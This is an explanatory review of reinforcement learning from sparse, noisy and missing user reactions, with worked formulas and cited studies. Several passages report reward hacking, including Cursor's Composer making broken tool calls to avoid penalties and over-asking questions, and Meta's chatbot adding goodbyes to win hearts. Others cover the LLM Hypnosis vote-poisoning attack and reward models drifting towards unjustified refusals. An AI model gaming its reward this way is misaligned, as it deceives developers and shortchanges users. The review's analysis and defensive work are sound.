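Their review contains examples of both. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, leaving a retention of only 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. Egashira and colleagues instead rewarded any answer containing the word "python" in a set of arithmetic tasks. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When wrong answers were rewarded for opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%.

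A model can exploit such an error only if it sometimes produces the trigger by chance and gains enough reward from it. When the checker rewarded a trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. An assistant that never apologises cannot learn that apologies are rewarded, but if it apologises in one answer out of a hundred, policy-gradient training can make apologies common.

This distinction helps explain why some researchers report that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others report that noisy data are destructive. Gupta and Joshi point out that the reassuring results come from random errors. Zhu and Kang, who reported serious harm, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction based on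 error rates failed in this case even when it used the true rates.

Random errors can also do serious harm. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although the retention was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors caused losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points. These losses could still fit the claim that errors change only the speed of learning, because the team trained for a fixed time and penalised departures from the original model, and both choices can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy.

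Some researchers advise developers to avoid false positives above all, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising retention. Researchers also disagree about why random rewards can improve some models. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Because random rewards contain no information about the answers, the training method may instead have strengthened useful habits that the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before.

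A model can therefore improve after training even if the rewards were uninformative. To check for this, a developer who trains on users' reactions should also train a model on the same reactions in random order, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with eBay's star ratings.

### From automatic checkers to people

These experiments tested automatic checkers, not human reactions. They also covered a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. The equations carry over to human reactions because they do not depend on where an error comes from, but the tolerance for errors may not carry over. Flipping 40% of rewards at random favors no particular kind of answer, whereas people may be more forgiving of answers that are polite, confident or long.

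Differences between users are less worrying. Someone who thanks the assistant for everything provides no useful signal, but does not favour one answer over another if the assistant would have answered other users the same way. The problem arises when users share a bias towards certain answers. For example, Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots that complied with harmful requests.

Users also differ from automatic checkers in ways that error rates do not measure. A checker scores every attempt, but many users give no feedback. A mathematics problem usually has an agreed answer against which to count errors. To count errors in advice about a difficult colleague, the developer must first decide what counts as success, and reasonable experts may disagree about that.

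### Users who send false signals on purpose

Some users may try to manipulate the training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change how a model responds to everyone, using only prompts and votes on its answers. In experiments on small open models, the votes made the models more likely to accept false claims, including invented financial news, and to write insecure code. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed the harm.

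A few hundred malicious votes had measurable effects, even among thousands of ordinary ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, not their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attack because it mostly concerns other subjects. The false claims appeared much less often when the models answered open questions than when they chose between two statements, but the insecure code appeared in both kinds of test.

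This is an extreme case of error that depends on the answer. Nearly every vote on the targeted claim is wrong, while other votes are as reliable as before. A hundred malicious votes among ten thousand honest ones would change the average error rate by only about one percentage point.

The researchers used explicit votes and training methods other than REINFORCE or GRPO, and they could not test the safeguards in commercial systems. But a user can fake thanks as easily as a vote, and a policy-gradient method would also reinforce an answer that received fake thanks. Limiting how much each account can contribute would make the attack harder for someone with one account, but not for someone with many.

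## What missing reactions do to a policy-gradient update

Most of an assistant's answers draw no reaction. With plain REINFORCE, a developer can give these answers a reward of 0, which has the same effect as discarding them because neither changes the weights. Whether this distorts training depends on why users stay silent.

To isolate the effect of silence, suppose the reader makes no mistakes and scores each success +1 and each failure −1. An answer that succeeds with probability p then has a true average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

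### Silence that leaves the better answer ahead

If every answer has the same chance c of getting a reaction, an answer that succeeds with probability p has an average recorded reward of c · (2p − 1). The expected gradient shrinks to c times its full size but keeps its direction. When c is 0.15, an answer that succeeds 70% of the time averages 0.06 instead of 0.4, and one that succeeds half the time still averages 0.

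Unhappy users may speak up more than happy ones. Let satisfied users react with probability u and dissatisfied users with probability d, whichever answer they saw. Then

average recorded reward = u · p − d · (1 − p) = (u + d) · p − d

The −d at the end is the same for every answer, so it drops out of the expected gradient. The rest rises with p, so training still favours the answer that succeeds more often. If 10% of satisfied users say thanks and 50% of dissatisfied users complain, the answer with a 70% success rate averages a reward of −0.08 and the one with a 50% success rate averages −0.20. Both averages are negative, but the better answer's is 0.12 higher, which is 30% of the true difference.

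This result holds only when there are just two outcomes. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that most people who click a thumbs button are either very satisfied or very dissatisfied. Suppose one answer mildly pleases everyone (+0.5), while another delights 60% of users (+1) and infuriates 40% (−1), for an average of 0.2. If mildly pleased users never react, but half of the delighted users and half of the infuriated users do, the first answer averages 0 and the second 0.1, so training would favour the riskier answer.

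### Talkative users get more weight

Coverage also varies between situations. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example that people often copy a good factual answer for their notes but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. If copying were the reward, factual questions would therefore influence the weights more than casual chat. Situations that the reader scores more accurately similarly have more influence.

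The consequences are worse when the assistant cannot tell its users apart. Suppose 70% of users want brief answers and react 5% of the time, while 30% want long answers and react 25% of the time, whichever length they get. The average reward is then 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.04 for a brief answer and +0.04 for a long one. Training moves the assistant towards long answers, which most users dislike, because most of the reactions come from the minority who want them.

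Real differences in coverage can be larger than this. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which feedback was over 28 times as common for some types of interaction as for others.

### Silence that depends on the action

Missing reactions can reverse a preference between two answers when one draws reactions more often than the other, even if silence is random for each answer.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
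|---|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 0% | 40% |
| True average reward | −1 | −0.2 |
| Coverage | 15% | 90% |
| Average recorded reward | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Answer A always fails, but REINFORCE raises its probability because users seldom react to the failures. REINFORCE keeps favoring A as long as A's coverage, the share of cases in which users react, is below 18%.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the recorded reactions are mostly negative or mostly positive. Complaints outnumber thanks in chat logs, so an answer gains from low coverage, and training favours answers that people ignore. If a developer records only positive signals, such as hearts or copying, an answer gains from high coverage, and training favours answers that invite a reaction.

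### How a baseline scores silence

Subtracting a baseline gives silent cases a nonzero advantage even though their reward is 0. If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the average recorded reward is −0.165. Using that average as the baseline gives every silent case an advantage of +0.165, so the update slightly reinforces whichever action was followed by silence. If thanks outnumbered complaints, the baseline would be positive and the update would slightly discourage those actions instead. Subtracting the same baseline from every case does not change the expected gradient, so the expected update still favors A.

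The developer could instead leave out the silent cases and compare each recorded reward with the average of the recorded rewards, which is about −0.31 in the example. A's average push is then 0.15 × (−1 + 0.31), or about −0.10, and B's is 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.31), or about +0.10, so training now favours B, the better answer.

This works because silence was random for each answer. Suppose instead that one answer sounds so confident that only 5% of dissatisfied users object, while 50% object to a more cautious answer. For either answer, 10% of satisfied users say thanks. If the confident answer succeeds half the time and the cautious one 70% of the time, two thirds of the reactions to the confident answer are positive, compared with about a third for the cautious one. Comparing reactions only with other reactions still favours the confident answer, even though it succeeds less often.

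Subtracting a baseline doesn't help the assistant learn which action is better if one of them never draws a reaction. Users of the email assistant might never react when it ignores an ambiguous request. If cancelling the meeting were the only other choice, all the recorded rewards would come from cancelling, so the baseline would equal their average and the expected update would be zero. The assistant would no longer learn to ignore these emails, but it would not learn to handle them either.

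### Why live users rarely provide comparison groups

Live users normally see only one answer to a prompt, so they rarely react to the group of answers that GRPO compares. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask useful clarifying questions, runs four complete dialogues for each training episode, which would require a live user to hold the same conversation four times.

Even with groups, silence would remove much of the signal. GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group get the same reward. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), this happened in 74% of groups on a set of programming tasks, where most attempts earned 0. Those zeros were known failures, but a group of silent users would also produce no update. With eight users and 15% coverage, all eight would stay silent 27% of the time. If one complained and seven stayed silent, dividing by the group's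 standard deviation would give the criticised answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If the one user who reacted gave thanks instead, the signs would be reversed, and GRPO would discourage the seven answers that got no reaction.

The DAPO method keeps sampling answers until a group contains different rewards. With live users, that would mean showing alternatives to more people until someone reacted. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids groups by sampling one answer per prompt and keeping a baseline from earlier results. This suits live users better, but the same conversation rarely occurs twice, so the developer would have to estimate the baseline from similar conversations.

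### How much more data training needs

Missing and wrong reactions compound each other. Suppose both occur at random, where c is the coverage and e is the share of recorded reactions with the wrong sign. The difference between two answers' average recorded rewards then shrinks to c(1 − 2e) times its true size, where 1 − 2e is the signal retention.

The recorded reward is +1 or −1 in a share c of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average square is c. If the answers succeed about half the time, their average rewards are close to 0, and the variance is approximately c, compared with 1 under full feedback. The number of cases needed to detect a difference is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. Compared with full and correct feedback, it therefore grows by a factor of about

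c / [c(1 − 2e)]² = 1 / [c(1 − 2e)²]

| Coverage | No wrong signs | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | One third wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 15% | 7 | 10 | 19 | 60 |
| 5% | 20 | 31 | 56 | 180 |
| 1% | 100 | 156 | 278 | 900 |

These figures count all the assistant's answers, including those with no reaction. Low coverage alone means reactions take longer to collect, but it does not change how many a developer needs. That number rises when some reactions have the wrong sign, by a factor of nine if a third do.

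A cautious reader, which discards some reactions, can therefore need less data than one that scores them all. If scoring every reaction gets a third of the signs wrong, the cautious reader could discard almost eight ninths of the reactions and still need less data, provided that its remaining scores were all correct. It would also have to discard reactions to different answers at the same rate. Otherwise, the chance that feedback is missing would depend on the answer.

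The formula is less accurate for a good assistant. If about 90% of answers succeed and the developer scores silence as 0, 15% coverage multiplies the data needed by about 17 rather than 7, because the many zeros are far from the usual reward of +1. If the developer instead leaves out silent cases and subtracts the average recorded reward, the factor returns to about 7.

For NaRLE, the formula predicts that the noisy condition needs nine times as many emails as the condition with correct partial feedback. This fits the slower learning that Zhou and colleagues reported. Longer training might have closed the accuracy gap of nearly 10 points on the six-action task.

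Alternatively, a run of wrong rewards may have made some correct actions so unlikely that the models rarely tried them again. Training with nine times as many emails would help distinguish between these explanations.

### How Cursor's models responded to missing penalties

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it can decline to suggest anything. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

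0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. If 0.25 were added to the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions, they would become 1 and 0, while the reward for showing nothing would stay at 0. The model would then receive no penalty for making a suggestion at every keystroke. With a more complex version of the reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which works out to about as many accepted suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

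In March 2026, Cursor described training its coding agent, Composer, in five-hour cycles that are nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it stops improving the reward.

In the company's A/B test, response times fell by 10.3%, while more edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-ups became rarer.

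During this training, Composer exploited two gaps in its rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, a proper attempt averages less than 0 when its chance of success is below half. A broken call avoided any penalty, so it was the better option on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures.

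The other gap was that the reward partly depended on the code Composer changed, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful because a request may be ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking more. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

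Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to finish their work, so the company can treat each trick as a bug report and use it to improve the training system. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a model with a higher reward is a better model.

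The argument applies only to tricks that both annoy users and leave a record in the rewards. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the software discarded those cases. The A/B figures could also improve if a model avoided difficult edits, since its remaining edits would be safer and draw fewer complaints. To rule this out, a developer has to track how often the model edits, as Cursor did.

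Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before a user checks the result, which would make reactions rarer but clearer. By the formula above, halving the coverage would be worthwhile if the share of wrong signs fell from 20% to below about 7%.

### Weighting reactions by their probability

Inverse-probability weighting, a standard correction for missing data, divides each recorded reward by the probability of a reaction. In the example of brief and long answers, a reaction from someone who wants brief answers would count 1/0.05 = 20 times, and one from someone who wants long answers 1/0.25 = 4 times. The brief answer's average then becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, its true value. The same method would restore the −1 average of the answer that always fails but has only 15% coverage.

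Weighting each reaction by the inverse of its probability increases variance. If users react with a probability of 1%, each reaction counts 100 times, and a few unusual users can dominate an update. The method can't correct for cases where the probability is 0, because there are no reactions to weight.

The developer must also estimate the probability that each user reacts. A model can learn to predict this from the situation and the answer, because the developer always knows whether a user reacted. But the probability may also depend on whether the user was satisfied, which the developer does not know for silent users.

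Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much this matters for measuring an assistant's quality. They took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, and grouped the prompts by topic. Dropping prompts that fitted no topic left about 10,000 answers, with a true success rate of 62.5%. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers.

When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting the ratings by topic gave almost exactly the true success rate. When dissatisfied users were also up to 10 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, the plain average of the ratings was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%.

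Morandi and Viswanathan explain that each topic has two measurements but three unknowns: the true success rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 5% of answers get praise and 10% get complaints. The assistant might succeed half the time, with 10% of satisfied and 20% of dissatisfied users responding. Or it might succeed 80% of the time, with 6.25% and 50% responding. Both explanations produce exactly the observed rates, so more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

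One solution is to add rough assumptions about how often people respond. Assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond, and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. When the two groups were in fact equally likely to respond, the estimate based on these assumptions was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

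A developer can rank two answers without knowing their true success rates, as long as satisfied users respond at the same rate to both answers and dissatisfied users do too. If either group's response rate may differ between the answers, the developer cannot be sure of the ranking.

### Using signals that are always available

Signals that the software records in every case can reduce the variance of weighting. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, combine a reward that is often missing with secondary signals, such as clicks or reading time. Their method, HyPeR, also handles data from an older policy. For on-policy data, its estimate for a single case is essentially

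estimated reward = prediction + (o / c) · (r − prediction)

The prediction is the expected reward given the situation, the answer and the secondary signals. The indicator o is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, c is the probability of a reaction, and r is the recorded reward.

Suppose copied answers have an average reward of 0.6, and 20% of them receive explicit feedback, either thanks (reward 1) or a complaint (reward −1). HyPeR assigns 0.6 to a copied answer with no feedback, 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.6 to one with thanks, and 0.6 − 1.6 / 0.2 = −7.4 to one with a complaint. Inverse-probability weighting alone would assign 0, 5 and −5. Both methods average 0.6, but HyPeR reduces the variance from about 4.6 to 3.2. A poor prediction would increase the variance without biasing the average, because the weighted correction removes the prediction's error.

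One test of HyPeR used records of 1,411 people who had each watched the same 3,317 short videos. The reward was watch time divided by video length, and it was hidden in 80% of cases. HyPeR scored higher on a weighted sum of the reward and the secondary signals than methods that used only the recorded rewards or only the secondary signals. But two of the four secondary signals were calculated from watch time, so they revealed part of the hidden reward, which a reaction such as copying an answer might not do.

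In simulations, putting some weight on the secondary signals even improved the main reward when that reward was rarely available. These signals added some bias but made the gradient less noisy.

Takehi and colleagues assume that the chance of seeing a reward depends only on the situation. Their weighting can therefore correct for talkative users whom the software can identify, but not for answers that discourage complaints. They did not test this harder problem, because every reward in their experiments had the same chance of being missing.

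### Rewards that are missing because of their value

When users don't react, later events may still show how they fared. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use what happens next to recover missing rewards when whether a reward is missing depends on its value. For example, a patient who feels worse may skip a questionnaire, but the hospital still records the next blood test.

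To apply the idea to an assistant, suppose that after known successes 10% of users redo the work themselves the next day, and after known failures 60% do. The method looks for two substitute scores, one for redoing the work and one for leaving it, that reproduce the known rewards on average:

0.1 · redo + 0.9 · leave = 1

0.6 · redo + 0.4 · leave = −1

The solution is a reward of −2.6 when a user redoes the work and 1.4 when the user leaves it. If 25% of silent users redo the work, their average reward is 0.25 × (−2.6) + 0.75 × 1.4 = 0.4, which corresponds to a success rate of 70%. The developer does not need to know how satisfaction affects the chance of a reaction.

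For this to work, the later event must depend on the reward but not on whether the user reported it. That is plausible for a blood test but less so for an assistant. A user who complains may get a corrected answer and have no reason to redo the work, while an equally dissatisfied user who stays silent still has a reason to. The two equations would then underestimate how often a failure leads to redone work, and the substitute scores would be wrong for silent users.

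Wei and colleagues tested the method on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The reward was the improvement in an organ-failure score, and they hid 20% to 80% of the rewards. Their estimates stayed close to those based on all the data, while the other methods had larger errors. But the patient's recorded condition included the organ-failure score, so the next record revealed the missing reward almost directly. An assistant's developer would rarely have such an informative signal. Also, the method only estimates how well a given policy would perform and does not train one.

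### Rewards that nobody ever sees

The learner may never see some rewards. In a monitored Markov decision process, a theoretical model of reinforcement learning, every action has a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the learner sees it. The monitor could be a human supervisor who sometimes leaves the room. The supervisor's preferences stay the same, but the learner sees no rewards while the supervisor is away.

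*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The learner sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best long-term behaviour is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner must first press it to find out that the large coin is worth more.

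Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that an action is good until its rewards show otherwise. In the corridor, such an algorithm keeps collecting the small coin, because it is nearer and no visible reward contradicts the assumption. Parisi and colleagues make the learner return regularly to whatever it has tried least, including the button. They prove that it eventually learns the best behaviour if it can reach every situation, if every reward is visible under some circumstances, and if the monitor never shows a false reward. The last condition fails when users' reactions are misread, which is common.

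If even one reward is never visible, there may be no way to learn the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between three directions. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the learner can never see which. The paper's algorithm first makes sure it has tried hard enough to see every reward, then assumes the worst about any that remain hidden, so it chooses the gold even if the third direction leads to the treasure.

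*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if every policy could be the best one, for example when no reward is ever visible.

On a scale from −1 to +1, scoring silence as 0 instead assumes that the hidden reward is in the middle of the range, which is why an email assistant could learn to ignore difficult requests. Scoring silence as −1 would discourage this, but it would also discourage any helpful action that never draws a reaction. A developer could also ask a random sample of users for a rating, whichever action the assistant took. Some of them would not answer, and whether they answered could again depend on how satisfied they were.

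## Reward models learned from reactions

A developer can train a reward model to predict users' reactions instead of waiting for users to react to each answer. The developer collects past conversations, labels the answers that drew thanks, complaints or hearts, and trains the reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the answer. The reward model can then score any new answer, and a policy-gradient method can use the score as its reward.

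A reward model learned from reactions can score answers that got no reaction and answers that no user has seen, neither of which live reactions can score. GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, and the policy can generate eight without anyone having to read them.

A reward model's scores contain no information about users beyond the reactions it was trained on. Suppose answer A satisfies 90% of users, and one in a thousand satisfied users gives it a heart. Answer B satisfies only 60% but ends with a warm goodbye, and two in a thousand satisfied users give it a heart. A then gets a heart 0.09% of the time and B 0.12%, so a reward model that predicts hearts perfectly scores B higher. The model's scores are also unreliable for answers unlike any in its training data, and training the policy on them favours the answers it overrates most.

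### Predicting hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues built a reward model of this kind for Meta's chatbot and called the whole method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher rate of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give hearts and come back.

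Because hearts are very rare, the researchers raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% in their training set of a million answers. They labeled every other answer 0, whether the user had disliked it or simply moved on. The reward model, based on a small version of Llama, takes up to ten turns of conversation and the answer as input. When comparing an answer that received a heart with one that did not, it scores the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

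Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which live users don't provide. To measure how much accuracy is lost without them, the team took a public set of comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

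The team then checked whether the score could predict users' behaviour. For ten past versions of the chatbot, they averaged the reward model's scores on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so this is good evidence that the score can rank ordinary versions, but weaker evidence about a version that has learned to raise the score.

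For training, Han and colleagues combined the heart score with scores from two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The policy, a larger Llama model, wrote four answers to each prompt. They updated the policy using the selected answer, with a penalty for departing from the original model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on the heart score.

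| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. The starting rate was 0.1%, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval for that rise is about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version is about 1% to 19%. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one user can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

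The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, apparently because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with a goodbye to that message and to each one after it.

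Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a surface feature that correlates with positive feedback instead of improving its answers. They limited it by lowering the weight of the heart reward. They also suggest giving that reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this and regard the problem as unsolved.

The reward model also sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering out unsafe conversations barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore advise developers to use it alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety when deciding whether to release a new version. They warn that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

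### A satisfaction scale from follow-up messages

A written reply can show more degrees of satisfaction than a heart reaction. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on WildChat conversations. They used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. "Great idea, could I freeze it too?" would count as positive engagement.

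Most messages are unclear. In a preliminary sample of 10,000, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers told the language model to choose "unclear" unless it had strong evidence. They then reclassified an unclear message as positive if the user had praised an answer within two turns and the two messages were similar in meaning. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. The researchers had checked the idea on 20 cases, and 18 supported it. They left the remaining unclear messages out of the final data.

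The researchers' instructions also allowed the language model to judge the assistant's answer itself when a user's message was unclear, and to label a good answer as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection. Some labels may therefore record the language model's opinion instead of the user's. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples. The researchers' figures imply that some 55,000 of these, or 29%, are positive, compared with only one in 18 of the clear reactions in the preliminary sample. The broader definition of positive feedback probably explains part of the difference, but it is uncertain how much of what the reward model learned came from users.

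Peng and colleagues also removed complaints about justified refusals, correcting only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. However, the corrections also made it more favourable to unjustified refusals. On harmless requests, it scored the helpful answer above a refusal in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%.

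Removing the unclear cases leaves four levels of user satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, then adds them to 1 to get the expected level, which is the score. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

The WildReward models were compared with eight conventional reward models, some of them almost nine times as large. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore an attractive style and choose the correct answer, the larger WildReward model was right 69.7% of the time, while the best conventional model was right 62.8% of the time. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger WildReward model scored 86.0%, well below the best result of 95.1%. Collecting the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

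WildReward was also well calibrated: its confidence closely matched its accuracy. On RM-Bench, the two differed by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, a conventional model. Accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the comparisons with the largest score differences. The researchers had used part of RM-Bench to convert score differences into confidence, so the calibration may be worse for real users' satisfaction.

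Peng and colleagues tested the scores in training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. A small Llama model wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt.

| Test | Before training | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
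| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average of six tests | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

When the original model wrote all the answers in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fixed answers no longer matched what the changing policy would write.

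The training prompts came from a different dataset, so WildReward was useful even for requests that none of its users had reacted to. The gains were largest on the last two tests before the average in the table, but an AI judge scored those tests, and the researchers did not try the trained model with live users.

### Adjusting for what each person usually gets

Neither of these reward models corrects for some people attracting or giving more reactions than others. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) tried a simple correction in Walter, a prototype that writes social-media posts about news articles. They collected posts from the network Bluesky and gave each one 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like. They then subtracted from each post's score the average score of roughly the last five posts with links by the same user.

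If a famous author who usually gets 200 points gets 210, and an unknown author who usually gets 5 gets 25, subtracting their usual scores leaves 10 and 20, so the unknown author's post counts as the greater success. This correction is incomplete because a large account's scores also vary more from post to post. An assistant's developer could similarly subtract each user's average reaction, so that thanks from someone who always says thanks would count for little.

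In plain REINFORCE, subtracting a number that depends only on the user would not change the expected gradient. The subtraction matters in Walter because Walter compares posts by different authors. To score a new post, it measures the post's similarity to each old one, multiplies this by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest result. This works like a very simple reward model, and a post can score well just by resembling one popular example.

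In an early run, Walter wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, it gave the same bare title and link in all eight attempts at a prompt. The attempts earned identical rewards, so the model had nothing to learn from. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition, but when several penalties applied at once, they outweighed the rewards, and the model began copying its instructions. They report better posts on six prompts after further changes. They call these results preliminary and have not yet tested whether real users engage more with the posts.

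### Learning what a reaction means

In all these methods, the developer decides in advance that a heart is good and a complaint is bad. Interaction-grounded learning doesn't require that decision. The learner sees a situation, acts and observes a reaction, and must work out both what the reaction means and which action to take. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) was motivated by devices such as prosthetic arms, whose users may each produce different brain signals when they are pleased.

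AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) explains the idea with a newly adopted dog, Lassie, who cannot tell her owner what she likes. The owner can still infer it from her reactions under two conditions. Rewards must be rare under random behaviour, so most things the owner tries should fail to please her. Her reactions must also depend consistently on whether she is pleased. A reaction that is rare overall but common after particular actions then probably means she liked them.

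Xie and colleagues' algorithm chooses a policy and a reader together. It looks for the pair that gives the policy's reactions the highest average score compared with the reactions to random behaviour. If reactions depend only on success, this difference equals

(policy's success rate − random success rate) × signal retention

The product is positive for a good policy with an accurate reader, but also for a bad policy with a reader that gets everything backwards. If one of ten actions is right, random behaviour succeeds 10% of the time. The correct pair then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 and the reversed pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the algorithm chooses the correct pair.

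With only two actions, random behaviour succeeds half the time, so both pairs score 0.5 and the algorithm cannot distinguish approval from disapproval. If random behaviour succeeds 80% of the time, the reversed pair outscores the correct one, 0.8 to 0.2, and the learner learns to choose actions that draw complaints. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that picks at random from several decent answers, since most of them would please the user.

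The consistency condition fails if an action draws a distinctive reaction whether or not the action helps the user. Suppose one of the ten actions is to ask "Shall I go on?", and users nearly always reply "yes" but rarely write it at other times. The algorithm could wrongly treat "yes" as approval and ask the question every time.

In a first test, the learner had to identify handwritten digits. After each guess, it saw a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what the pictures meant. From 60,000 random guesses, it learned to identify 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that received the true rewards. These reactions were unusually clear because they depended only on whether the guess was right.

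### When people react differently

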